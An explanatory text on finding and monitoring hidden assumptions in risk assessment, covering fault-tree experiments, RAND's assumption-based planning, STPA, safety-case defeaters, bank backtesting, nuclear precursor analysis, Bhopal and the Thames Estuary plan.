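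NASA's safety advisory panel warned in 2014 that the actual risk of its new rocket and crew capsule "could be significantly higher than the calculated or 'advertised' risk". It asked for a healthy margin between the calculated figure and the most that NASA would accept. Benjamin and colleagues suggest how large the margin should be:

| Extra risk to add, as a multiple of the calculated risk | Type of programme | Main evidence |
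|---|---|---|
| None | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with a stable failure rate | Several launchers after 125 flights |
| About 1 | New system, familiar technology, little time pressure, safety first | Delta rocket |
| About 2 | New technology, moderate time pressure, cost at least as important as safety | Atlas rocket |
| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety | Space shuttle |
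| Up to 9 | Technology well beyond past experience, extreme time pressure | Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets |

Suppose a new spacecraft has a calculated risk of one in 500 per flight and belongs in the shuttle's row. Adding an allowance of four times that risk brings the total to one in 100. If NASA's limit were one in 200, the craft would pass only if the allowance were left out.

The idea is sensible, but the multiples are rough. Most rows are based largely on one programme, and the researchers described each programme's management after they knew how it had turned out. The allowance for Delta looks generous, since they found almost no hidden risk in its early flights. But making no allowance is also an assumption, and these records suggest that it usually understates the risk of new systems.

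Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, put the missing risk into the fault tree itself, as a branch labelled "unknown causes". They start with a judgement about the system's total chance of failure, based on experience with similar systems, and work out how much of it the known causes leave unexplained. If the total is 30% and known causes account for 10%, and the two sets of causes are independent, the unknown causes have a probability of

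(0.3 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.22

The method depends heavily on the estimate of total risk. Rocket designers can get a reasonable estimate from past launches. Even mature launchers have failed about once in 200 launches, so a claimed failure rate of one in 5,000 for a new design should look suspicious. For a machine unlike any operated before, there may be no such history.

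## How can analysts find the assumptions they did not write down?

An allowance for unknown causes makes a risk estimate more realistic, but engineers can't use it to decide what to fix. Somebody still has to find the missing cause or the unwritten assumption that hid it. A psychology experiment from the 1970s suggests that people have trouble noticing gaps in a list even when the missing items are familiar.

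### The car that won't start

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe showing college students a fault tree for a car that fails to start. They first published the experiment in 1978, in a paper reprinted as *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012). The full tree had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would account for.

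Some students received a pruned tree with three of the six main branches removed. The researchers told everyone in the instructions that the main categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities. If the students with the pruned tree had allowed for the missing branches, they would have increased "all other problems" by the share that people who saw the full tree assigned to those branches. The researchers later repeated the experiment with car mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average.

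| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have been on the pruned tree | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 8% | 47% | 14% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 8% | 61% | 23% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6% | 44% | 22% |

People assigned most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. Students with the full tree attributed 26% of failures to the battery, while those whose tree lacked the starting system, ignition and mischief branches attributed 43% to it. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. A regulator who made the same mistake would think a plant safer because its analysts had left out possible causes of failure.

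Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, but their figures suggest a somewhat larger difference. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", while students given the same pruned tree moved about 16%. Some of this gap may be chance, because the groups of mechanics were small. However, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

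Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three possible explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People may not think of the missing causes (availability), may be unsure where a cause belongs and count it under a branch they can see (ambiguity), or may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). If trust is part of the problem, a thick, professional-looking report could make its gaps harder to notice.

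The experiment compares one group's guesses with another's rather than with repair records, so it shows that the guesses were inconsistent but not how wrong they were. The experimenters also didn't ask people to list what was missing. Safety engineers and planners have developed several methods for doing this.

### Working back from a plan

In the early 1990s, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a planning method while helping the US Army prepare for a future that had become very hard to predict. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the method, which starts with an existing plan and, ideally, the people who wrote it.

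The planners go through the plan looking for statements about what the organisation will do. For each one, they ask what the world would have to be like for this to be a sensible choice. "We will stress offensive operations" is a revealing statement because an army could stress defence instead, so there must be some belief behind the choice. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" reveals little, because no army would set out to produce bad ones.

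Tacit assumptions are harder to find. The Army's plan relied heavily on long-range weapons but included no fallback if they proved ineffective. Dewar and colleagues inferred that the plan's writers had assumed the weapons would work. After discussions with those writers, they agreed on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight tacit.

They then picked out what Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls the load-bearing assumptions. One explicit assumption was that the Army would conduct joint operations with the other services, while a tacit one concerned the effectiveness of long-range weapons. Dewar and colleagues print nine examples, and they thought only the tacit ones were arguably load-bearing. This is a good reason to look beyond the assumptions that planners have written down, although nine examples from one plan can't show that the pattern is usual.

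In the second step, the planners decide which assumptions are vulnerable. They choose how far ahead to look, then search for plausible events within that time that would make an assumption false. For the Army, Dewar and colleagues asked 16 experts to imagine that they had just woken from a 30-year sleep. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before saying what the Army should now be doing. By asking, they revealed which changes they thought would matter, without having to predict any. One expert, for example, asked whether the United States was still acting as the world's policeman. If it was not, the assumption that the Army would keep its main role in maintaining global stability could fail.

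The result is a short list of assumptions that the plan depends on and that could fail. Planners can then choose signposts (signs that an assumption is failing), shaping actions to keep it true, and hedging actions in case it fails anyway.

Planners who search for plausible events can miss the one that happens. The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. Dewar and colleagues could think of several ways this assumption might fail, such as the Europeans asking the troops to leave. They admit that people would not have picked the disappearance of the Soviet threat as the most plausible, but that is what happened. They therefore advise planners not to shorten the list too early. They also accept that planners can't know when they have found every assumption, and expect them to find more each time they repeat the exercise.

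Dewar recommends showing the list to outsiders with the note "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of". Outsiders will often add something that seems obvious, and Dewar says this reveals some of the most critical tacit assumptions. The instructions in the car experiment included a similar warning, which didn't help much. But those participants only had to divide up percentages, whereas Dewar's outsiders are invited to add to the list.

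Changing a plan may introduce new assumptions, so the search is worth repeating afterwards. In Dewar's example, a company modernises its factory to keep up with a competitor, and its finances now depend on interest rates staying stable for three years. Safety measures can also introduce assumptions. Slovic and colleagues report that dams and levees encourage people to build on flood plains. Floods become rarer, but each one does so much more damage that the average yearly loss rises.

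### Looking for unsafe commands

A fault tree usually starts with things that break, but some accidents happen although nothing has broken, as when the Mars Polar Lander was lost in 1999. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain that the lander's software was supposed to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, which was normal, but the software's requirements omitted it. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

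Leveson and Thomas teach a method meant to catch problems like this, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. The analysts first agree on which losses they want to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including people and software, with the commands that each controller can give and the feedback it receives. Next, they go through the commands one by one and look for circumstances in which each would be unsafe. A command can be unsafe in four ways, which Leveson and Thomas illustrate with an aircraft's automatic brakes:

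| What goes wrong with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | The brakes stay off during landing, although the crew has armed them |
| The controller gives it when it shouldn't | The brakes come on during a normal take-off |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The brakes come on too long after touchdown |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The brakes release before the plane has slowed to taxiing speed |

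Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe command could arise, for example through a broken sensor, a misleading display or a mistake in the requirements. They also look for ways a safe command might not be carried out. They can turn the results into new requirements, such as preventing the brakes from coming on during take-off.

For the Mars lander, the analysts would have had to consider the engines shutting down too early and then ask what could make the software do that. This should have led them to the leg sensors, and then to the unwritten assumption that a signal from the legs meant the lander had touched down.

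The four rows cover most of what can go wrong with a command, but analysts still have to think of the circumstances in which it goes wrong. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. This worked well until customers took the cars on a ferry. The ferry's movement triggered the devices, and nobody could drive the cars off at the other end. An analyst using STPA would have asked when disabling a car might be a mistake, but would still have had to think of a parked car being moved by a ferry.

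STPA's diagrams also leave out most physical layout. Leveson and Thomas say the diagrams don't usually show how close parts are to each other or how a fire might spread. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, cables for several safety systems ran close together, and according to Slovic and colleagues, a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems. A diagram of commands and feedback could show five separate systems without showing that their cables were side by side, so analysts would also need a floor plan or a walk around the plant to find this out.

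### Scoring an assumption

A thorough search can produce more assumptions than anyone has time to investigate. The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven suggested treating the possible failure of an assumption as a risk in itself, which he called assumption deviation risk. *Incorporating assumption deviation risk in quantitative risk assessments* (Khorsandi and Aven, 2017) proposes a partly numerical way to include this risk in an analysis. *An extended method for evaluating assumptions deviations in quantitative risk assessment* (Bani-Mustafa, Flage and colleagues) extends that method and tries it on flooding at a nuclear plant, using models from the French electricity company EDF.

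For each assumption, experts estimate how likely it is to be wrong and by how much. They also grade the strength of the knowledge behind those estimates. The analysts then calculate the margin, which is how far the affected inputs can change before the plant's calculated risk reaches the safety limit.

One of the assumptions was that analysts could estimate the probability of floods larger than any on record by extending the pattern of past river flows. The experts gave this a 50% chance of being wrong, in which case they thought the true probability would be 50% higher than the assumed one. The margin was only about 24%:

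24% − 50% = −26%

The negative result means the expected error would push the calculated risk over the limit. Since the error was also fairly likely and the experts' knowledge was strong, the assumption received the worst grade, "very critical". Bani-Mustafa and colleagues chose the safety limit for illustration, so this doesn't show that the real plant is unsafe. Of the ten assumptions they scored, four were very critical, two were not critical, and four fell in between. The four in between were deliberately pessimistic, but the experts had only weak knowledge for judging them.

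The method tests one assumption at a time, so it can miss a problem that arises when several are wrong together. Three of the ten assumptions affect the probability of the flood. If errors in two of them each raised that probability by 15%, either error alone would fit within the 24% margin. Together they would raise it by about 32% (1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.32), and the risk would exceed the limit.

The experts' estimates may also be too confident. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give a range they are 98% sure contains the true value, the value typically falls outside it 20–50% of the time, instead of the expected 2%. If the experts at a nuclear plant are similarly overconfident, they will often underestimate how wrong an assumption could be.

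Bani-Mustafa and colleagues also exclude assumptions about the model's structure, such as which paths to an accident it includes. They used a simplified model that reproduced about 68% of the original's risk, so an assumption that mattered only in the discarded part would not have received a score. The Reactor Safety Study had a similar weakness because its team looked for shared causes only in the event trees it had already selected.

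The method mostly ranks assumptions that somebody has already found, but scoring one assumption can reveal another. The analysts had assumed that nobody could predict or filter out the debris that might clog the water intake during a flood. The experts thought this was too pessimistic, partly because operators would see the river rising and clean the filters. That operators will manage to do this during a flood is a new assumption, which should also be scored.

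Flage and Askeland give guidance on writing down an assessment's background knowledge in a way that separates explicit assumptions from tacit ones. Langdalen, Abrahamsen and Abrahamsen (2020), in *A new framework to identify and assess hidden assumptions*, propose a framework for finding the assumptions hidden in that knowledge.

Such methods have not yet changed practice everywhere. In *Managing Assumptions in Climate Risk Assessments Using Assumption-Based Planning*, Eisinger, Hafver and colleagues (2025) report a preliminary finding that assessments of flood risk in a changing climate don't treat assumptions adequately, which makes it hard to tell how the results should change when conditions do. They think there are too many assumptions for analysts to study the uncertainty of each one separately, so they prefer to use RAND's method and monitor the assumptions over time.

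### Arguing against a safety case

People who write a safety case naturally look for evidence that the system is safe. Some engineers think these writers should spend more effort on defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. In eliminative argumentation, an approach developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, the writers attach defeaters to each part of the argument and then try to eliminate them. Confidence in the claim should grow as they eliminate more defeaters.

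Suppose a safety case claims that at least one of two backup pumps will start in an emergency. The evidence is that each pump started in 999 of 1,000 tests. A critic could attack this argument in three places:

- The claim may be false, because a flood could disable both pumps.
- The evidence may be bad, because the crew may have repeated failed tests without recording them.
- The evidence may be good but not support the claim, because tests of one pump at a time can't show how often both fail together.

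The last doubt exposes the assumption that the pumps fail independently. To remove that doubt, the engineers would need different evidence, such as the results of a search for causes that could affect both pumps.

Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer, and John Rushby, a computer scientist, include defeaters in Assurance 2.0, their approach to safety cases. They want writers to record the doubts they considered and how they answered them, so that reviewers don't have to start again. Writers can leave small doubts unresolved if they say so and justify it. But before accepting the case, they should be confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision.

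The writers of a safety case can't prove that they have listed every doubt, for the same reason that they can't prove a list of dangers complete. A long list of answered doubts may even make people overconfident, especially if the writers chose doubts that were easy to answer. An outsider challenging the case has an easier job, because he or she can see which doubts the writers considered and needs to find only one serious doubt that they missed.

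### How well do the searches work?

Much of the published praise for these methods comes from the people who developed them. Leveson and Thomas say that many evaluations have compared STPA with older methods, including fault trees and event trees. They report that in all of these evaluations STPA found every accident scenario the older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. Their handbook gives no figures and refers readers to presentations at STPA workshops.

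A team can lengthen its list of scenarios without improving it, by describing the same problem in several ways or including things that would do little harm. Counting the load-bearing assumptions each method revealed would be more informative. Leveson and Thomas offer stronger evidence from systems that had already had an accident the analysts didn't know about. In some of those cases, they say, only STPA found the cause. This is a good test because the right answer is known, but not to the analysts, so they can't work backwards from it. The evidence would be more convincing if independent researchers had chosen the accidents and reported how often each method failed.

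STPA may well find causes that other methods overlook, but Leveson and Thomas overstate the case when they write that including software and people ensures that an analysis covers all potential causes. The rental cars show how easily analysts can miss a familiar circumstance.

Dewar is more cautious about assumption-based planning. He writes that a typical application finds at least one or two tacit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, and that this often amazes the planners. In late 2000, for example, he and his colleagues told a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The head of planning agreed that considering a downturn would be prudent, but the market turned before the company had fully done so.

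Dewar admits that nobody can easily count the surprises a method has prevented. Even if an assumption fails, a company that prepared for the failure can't know how it would have fared otherwise. Dewar and colleagues suggested judging a planning method by whether planners find it useful. That is a fairly weak test, since people can enjoy an exercise and still miss the assumption that matters.

### Asking another team

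One way to find unwritten assumptions is to have a second team repeat the analysis. Around 2000, seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant in a European research project called ASSURANCE, and their estimates of how often the same accidents would happen differed widely. Such disagreement is worrying for a regulator, who would normally see only one report, but it helps analysts because they can trace the difference back to something that one team took for granted.

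Agreement is harder to interpret. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them and releasing them, and then seeing how many fish in a second catch have marks. Analysts can do the same with two lists. Suppose one team finds 20 assumptions and another finds 15, with 12 on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it is equally good at finding the others, its 15 should be 60% of the total, so the total is

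15 / 0.6 = 25

Together the teams have found 23 different assumptions, so about two should be missing.

This calculation works only if the teams search independently. It can estimate how many assumptions they missed through carelessness, but not how many they both take for granted. If both teams learned another 25 assumptions as students and have never questioned them, neither team will list them. The estimate will still be 25, but the true total will be 50.

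Slovic and colleagues describe a case in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high builders could raise an embankment before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. If each range had had a 50% chance and the errors had been independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128. The engineers may have relied on the same mistaken theory, or each may have been overconfident.

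Some organisations use a red team, a group whose job is to attack a plan or system. Its members have a better motive to find problems than the people who wrote the plan, but members with the same training as those people may overlook the same things. A second team of Boeing engineers might also have tested the 737's fuselage with blades, because they would have had the same theory of how the skin tears. People with different experience, such as mechanics who had seen the corroded joints, might have been more useful.

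Dewar and colleagues similarly think that finding the assumptions in a plan requires detailed knowledge of the organisation, but that outsiders may be better at thinking of events that could make those assumptions fail. An organisation can therefore have insiders list the assumptions and outsiders challenge them.

### Using AI to suggest risks

AI systems can suggest risks much more cheaply than a panel of experts, but they tend to suggest obvious ones. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, tried to get less obvious suggestions by giving AI agents different roles. They started with a few roles, such as developer, user and regulator. Each agent then named other people whom the product might affect, and those people became roles for new agents.

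The researchers connected the agents in close groups, with a few links between groups, and let them discuss the product's risks. They gave priority to risks raised by agents that linked otherwise separate groups. For a chatbot companion, the resulting risks scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty, on a five-point scale, than those from a single AI model, and about 0.5 points higher than those from a simpler group of agents. Their plausibility and severity ratings were no lower.

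In a second experiment, 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries worked in 11 teams. Some teams started from a list of risks written by AI practitioners, and the others started from a list the agents had produced. The teams with the agents' list identified more risks in total, and more risks involving whole social systems or the way people interact with chatbots.

These results are promising, but nobody yet knows how many of the new risks are real or would change a decision. Because every group started with a list, the experiment also can't show whether the agents' list helped people think of more risks or the practitioners' list held them back, as the pruned trees did with the students. Zhou and colleagues intend their tool to help people prepare for discussions with affected communities, not to replace those discussions. That seems wise, because agents with different roles may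 still have been trained on much the same text, and they could all miss a risk that the text leaves out.

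## How can a broken assumption be noticed in time?

An assumption can be true when analysts write it down and become false a few years later. Ariane 4's software was safe until engineers reused it in Ariane 5. Organisations therefore need a way to notice such changes before they cause an accident.

A leading indicator is a warning sign, seen before an accident, that an assumption has failed or is weakening. Companies have mostly looked for indicators that suit a whole industry, such as maintenance backlogs or the number of small leaks. Leveson thinks decades of work on these general indicators have achieved little. She proposes starting with the assumptions that make a particular system safe, and borrows the idea of tracking assumptions from RAND's planning method. Her main example of a plant that ignored such assumptions is Bhopal.

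### The tank at Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding 41 tonnes of methyl isocyanate at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Methyl isocyanate is highly toxic and gives off heat when it reacts with water. The tank's safety valve opened, and the gas spread over the people living nearby. IChemE's *Methyl Isocyanate Storage Tank Temperature Runaway* gives an official death toll of 2,153 and mentions unofficial estimates above 16,000. How the water got in is still disputed. Union Carbide suggested early on that somebody might have added it on purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls 'Deliberate' Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*.

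The plant's safety depended on the tank staying cold, and a refrigeration unit normally kept it at about 0°C. In June 1984 the plant switched the unit off, probably to save money. This made the plant more dangerous, and it also lost its early warning of a temperature rise, though accounts differ on how. Leveson writes that the plant raised the threshold of the temperature alarm to match. The Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), which summarises Union Carbide's own investigation, reports that staff disconnected the alarm and never reset it at a higher temperature.

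The plant's manual set the alarm at 11°C, according to *The Crime of Union Carbide*, a page on a campaign website. With the cooling off, the tank sat at 15 to 20°C, so a working alarm would have sounded constantly. This would have been maddening for the operators, but it would have correctly indicated that the tank was no longer cold.

### From an assumption to a warning

Leveson's method starts by tying each indicator to an assumption. She helped certify TCAS, a device that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision, and wrote down the assumptions behind its design. The designers expected that for 20 years from 1990 there would be no more than 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. A count of nearby aircraft is therefore a useful indicator. If it approaches 24, engineers know which assumption is failing and which calculations to redo. TCAS can't show an aircraft that has no working transponder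 (a radio that reports its position). A new kind of aircraft without one would make TCAS less safe even if every part of it still worked.

The next step, as in RAND's method, is to judge which assumptions could plausibly fail. Leveson doesn't ask how likely a failure is, because people often dismiss a real hazard as too unlikely. She would protect against any possible failure and ignore only events as implausible as a meteorite hitting an aircraft.

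A meteorite could hit an aircraft, so ignoring that possibility still requires a rough judgement of probability. Leveson accepts that plausibility is partly a substitute for likelihood. She argues that sorting assumptions into two crude groups leaves less room for error than giving each a figure such as 3.5 in ten million. People who ask whether an assumption could fail also have to think about how. But a long list of possible failures has no order of priority, so she ranks them by how much harm they could do.

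For each vulnerable assumption, the engineers then look for shaping and hedging actions. At Bhopal, refrigeration was a shaping action because it kept the tank cold. The scrubber, meant to neutralise escaping gas, and the flare tower, meant to burn it, were hedging actions. On the night of the leak, the scrubber was on standby and the flare was out of service.

Signposts are for changes that people can foresee. *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (Bloch and Vaughen, 2024) describes a series of changes at the plant that shows why signposts matter. Union Carbide's standards called for stainless steel pipes, because rust makes methyl isocyanate form a solid that clogs them. The plant's engineers chose cheaper carbon steel for the tanks' vent pipes, which was reasonable as long as a constant flow of nitrogen kept moist air out. Later, staff stopped using the pumps that emptied the tanks, presumably because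 they were unreliable, and pushed the chemical out with nitrogen pressure instead. This meant closing the vent valves, which interrupted the nitrogen flow. The pipes rusted and clogged, and staff began washing them with water, which could start a runaway reaction if it reached a tank. Bloch and Vaughen suspect that an attempt to clean a clogged valve caused the disaster.

Each change solved an immediate problem. If the engineers had recorded that they chose the steel assuming a constant nitrogen flow, they could have treated any plan to interrupt that flow as a signpost that triggered a review.

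Finally, somebody has to be responsible for checking each indicator and acting on it. Leveson wants every entry to state the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it fails. She suggests that the person responsible may need to work outside the project, away from its deadlines and budget. People should also agree on the response beforehand, because they tend to explain away bad news once it arrives. An entry for the Bhopal tank might have looked like this:

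| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The tank stays below 5°C |
| Shaping action | Refrigeration |
| Hedging actions | A working scrubber and flare, and an empty spare tank |
| Signpost | Any proposal to switch off the refrigeration |
| Leading indicator | The temperature rises above 5°C |
| Response | Find the cause within the hour, and empty the tank if it can't be cooled |
| Person responsible | A safety manager who doesn't answer for the plant's costs |

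There is some evidence that the method is practical. Leveson reports that researchers used a version of it at a drinking water plant and identified 43 warning signs, only six of which the plant was already using. The managers thought 14 of the signs important enough to add to their safety system. This shows the method can find indicators that managers value, but not that it prevents accidents. At Bhopal, moreover, people already had much of the information. An audit two years before the accident had found many of the safety devices broken or inadequate, but Union Carbide didn't make sure they were fixed.

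### Counting a bank's bad days

Banks can test one of their assumptions every trading day. A bank with a 99% one-day value at risk of $10 million expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in 100. If these larger losses, called breaches, are much more common than that, the bank's model is probably wrong.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking regulation, turned this into a formal test in its *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996). Banks count their breaches over the latest 250 trading days, about a year. A correct model should produce 2.5 breaches on average. Up to four breaches put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. In the yellow zone, the regulator normally makes the bank hold more capital unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the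 increase is meant to be automatic.

The committee chose these limits by working out how often luck would mislead the regulator. If each day has a 1% chance of a breach, independently of the others, the probability of exactly k breaches in 250 days is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For zero to four breaches, this gives 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, which add up to 89.2%. A correct model therefore leaves the green zone about 11% of the time through bad luck alone.

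Now suppose breaches are twice as common as the bank believes. With 0.02 in place of 0.01 and 0.98 in place of 0.99, the probabilities for zero to four breaches add up to about 44%, which is the chance that the faulty model stays green for the year.

Moving the limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other:

| Breaches needed to raise the alarm | False alarm with a correct model | Missed: breaches twice as common as stated | Missed: breaches five times as common |
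|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.7% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 0.5% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 76.4% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 97.0% | 19.5% |

No single cut-off in the table does well on both measures, so the Basel Committee used three zones instead. A bank with five breaches has to explain them but doesn't automatically lose the use of its model. The Committee's current rules, in *Internal models approach*, keep the same limits, although the middle zone, formerly yellow, is now called amber.

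The regulator could reduce both errors by waiting for more data, but the bank would keep using the faulty model in the meantime. Over 1,000 trading days, or about four years, a correct model should produce 10 breaches and the faulty one 20. An alarm set at 15 breaches would wrongly flag a correct model about 8% of the time and miss the faulty one about 10% of the time.

Any monitor that relies on chance events has to balance false alarms against delay. If the regulator starts counting from zero, a correct model takes 500 days on average to reach its fifth breach, and a model with twice as many breaches takes 250. Setting the alarm at the third breach would cut the average delay for the faulty model to 150 days, but the correct model would trigger a false alarm after 300 days on average. Large errors are much easier to catch. If breaches are five times as common as stated, the fifth one comes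 after about 100 days.

Even with a reasonable threshold, most alarms can be false if faulty models are rare. Suppose 90 of 100 banks have a correct model, and at the other ten, breaches happen twice as often as the model states. If five breaches in a year set off the alarm, about ten of the correct models and six of the faulty ones should trigger it, so more than 60% of the alarms would be false. Regulators could easily get used to treating a yellow result as bad luck.

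The calculation also assumes that breaches are independent, but one market crisis can cause several within weeks. The committee recognises this, but wants regulators to excuse a red result only in the most extraordinary circumstances. The test has a more serious weakness as a measure of danger, because it counts breaches and ignores their size. A bank whose only breach was a one-day loss of 20 times its value at risk would stay green. The committee tells regulators to worry more about large breaches, but leaves this to their judgement.

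### Near misses at nuclear plants

Meltdowns are too rare for nuclear regulators to count them as banks count bad days, so the NRC studies events that might have led to one. The reviewers who criticised the Reactor Safety Study in 1978 recommended this, and the accident at Three Mile Island the next year made it more urgent. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Plant owners have to report certain kinds of failure, and a contractor screens out about 85% of these reports. For the rest, analysts put what went wrong into a risk model of the plant and, where necessary, calculate how much more likely core damage became.

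The imaginary plant with two backup pumps shows how this works. Suppose inspectors discover that one pump had been broken for a whole year. With the same failure rates as before for the main cooling water, the other pump and the operators, the chance of core damage during that year was

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. If both pumps had been broken, it would have been 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 100. The NRC calls a fault a precursor if it adds at least one in a million to the probability of core damage, and a significant precursor if it adds at least one in 1,000. One broken pump would therefore count as a precursor and two as a significant precursor, even if the main cooling never failed that year.

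The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors for 2024 and 74 over ten years, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of the 74 account for about 65% of the total risk, so the number of precursors is a poor measure of the risk. The report also attributes 16 precursors in three years to failures of emergency diesel generators, which equals the record. The trend over the decade isn't statistically significant, but with so few events a real increase could take years to detect.

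A serious near miss came to light in February 2002 at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. Workers found leaks in three of the nozzles through which the control rods enter the top of the reactor vessel. When they began to repair one nozzle, it came loose. Acid in the leaking cooling water had eaten a cavity in the surrounding steel, which was normally 165 mm thick, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) reports that over an area of about 16.5 square inches, only the stainless steel lining was left to hold in the cooling water. The vessel's designers had not counted on the lining to withstand the pressure. The nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

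The plant had two other faults at the time. After a large leak, debris could have clogged the sump that would supply the emergency pumps with water. Debris could also have wrecked the high-pressure pumps, because of a design flaw dating from the plant's opening. With a sound reactor vessel, each of these faults would probably have added only a few chances in a million to the risk. But the corroded vessel made a large leak far more likely, and the other two faults would have made it harder to keep the core cool afterwards. The NRC estimated that the three faults together added six in 1,000 to the probability of core damage over a year.

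The NRC finished this analysis almost three years after workers found the cavity. Precursor analysis can show how serious a problem was and which weaknesses deserve attention elsewhere, but only after somebody has found the problem. The inspectors at Davis-Besse were looking for cracks that might let the pressure shoot a nozzle out of the vessel. The industry was worried about those cracks and had not expected a leak to dissolve so much of the vessel itself. Staff had seen signs of the damage, such as boric acid deposits on the vessel and air filters that kept clogging with rust, but had treated them as separate maintenance problems.

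### Self-driving cars and the Thames

Developers of self-driving cars have a similar problem, because serious crashes are too rare to provide quick feedback. UL 4600, a voluntary American safety standard for automated vehicles first published in 2020, calls for safety performance indicators. Each has a threshold and measures whether a claim in the car's safety case is still true.

Suppose a developer claims that its cars pass within a metre of a cyclist no more than once per 100,000 km. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 200 km a day, covers 300,000 km in 15 days. If the fleet has no close passes in that time, the rule of three supports the claim with 95% confidence. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and the same fleet would need about 22 years to drive that far. If close passes are too common, the developer has a defeater for the safety case and has to fix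 the cars or change the argument, even though nobody has been hurt.

An indicator such as a self-driving car's count of close passes can fail for the same reason as the car. If the cameras miss a cyclist, the car may drive too close and also fail to record it. The count would then be lowest when the cameras missed the most cyclists. Developers need a separate check, such as people reviewing a sample of the video.

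The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the UK's Environment Agency published in 2012, uses indicators over a much longer period. It sets out how to protect London and the estuary from tidal floods until the end of the century. Nobody knows how fast the sea will rise, so the planners prepared several sequences of flood-defence works and did not commit to one. They track ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the flood defences and how often the Thames Barrier closes. They review the indicators about every five years and the whole plan about every ten.

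In a plan like this, the alarm has to come early enough for people to finish building:

trigger level = highest safe level − (rate of rise × years needed to build)

If a sea wall is safe for up to 60 cm of sea-level rise and takes 20 years to replace, work has to start when the rise reaches 40 cm, assuming the sea rises by 1 cm a year. At 1.5 cm a year, work has to start at 30 cm. The trigger for starting work therefore depends on an assumption about the future rate of rise, and that assumption also needs monitoring.

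In its 2023 update, the Environment Agency moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also set 2040 as the deadline for choosing what should eventually replace or improve the barrier. Changes like these were easier to make because the original plan had scheduled the reviews.

The indicators still need interpretation. In the winter of 2013–14 the barrier closed 50 times, far more than usual, but 41 of those closures were to relieve flooding from the river. Someone who saw only the total might have concluded that the sea was rising much faster than expected.

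The plan has two advantages that Davis-Besse lacked. The sea rises slowly enough to leave time to build a wall, and anyone can measure its level. The steel at Davis-Besse was hidden under the deposits that should have been a warning.

### Why people miss the signals

People often see a warning and get used to it. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how this happened at NASA. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint in the space shuttle's booster rockets. The designers did not expect hot gas to damage the rings, but after the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had. They investigated, decided there was still enough margin, and kept flying. When later flights showed more damage, they widened the range they considered acceptable. In January 1986 a joint failed, and Challenger broke up with seven people on board.

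Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from the original standard because nothing bad has happened yet. She found that NASA's managers had followed their review procedures rather than knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule, and that each decision looked reasonable next to the one before.

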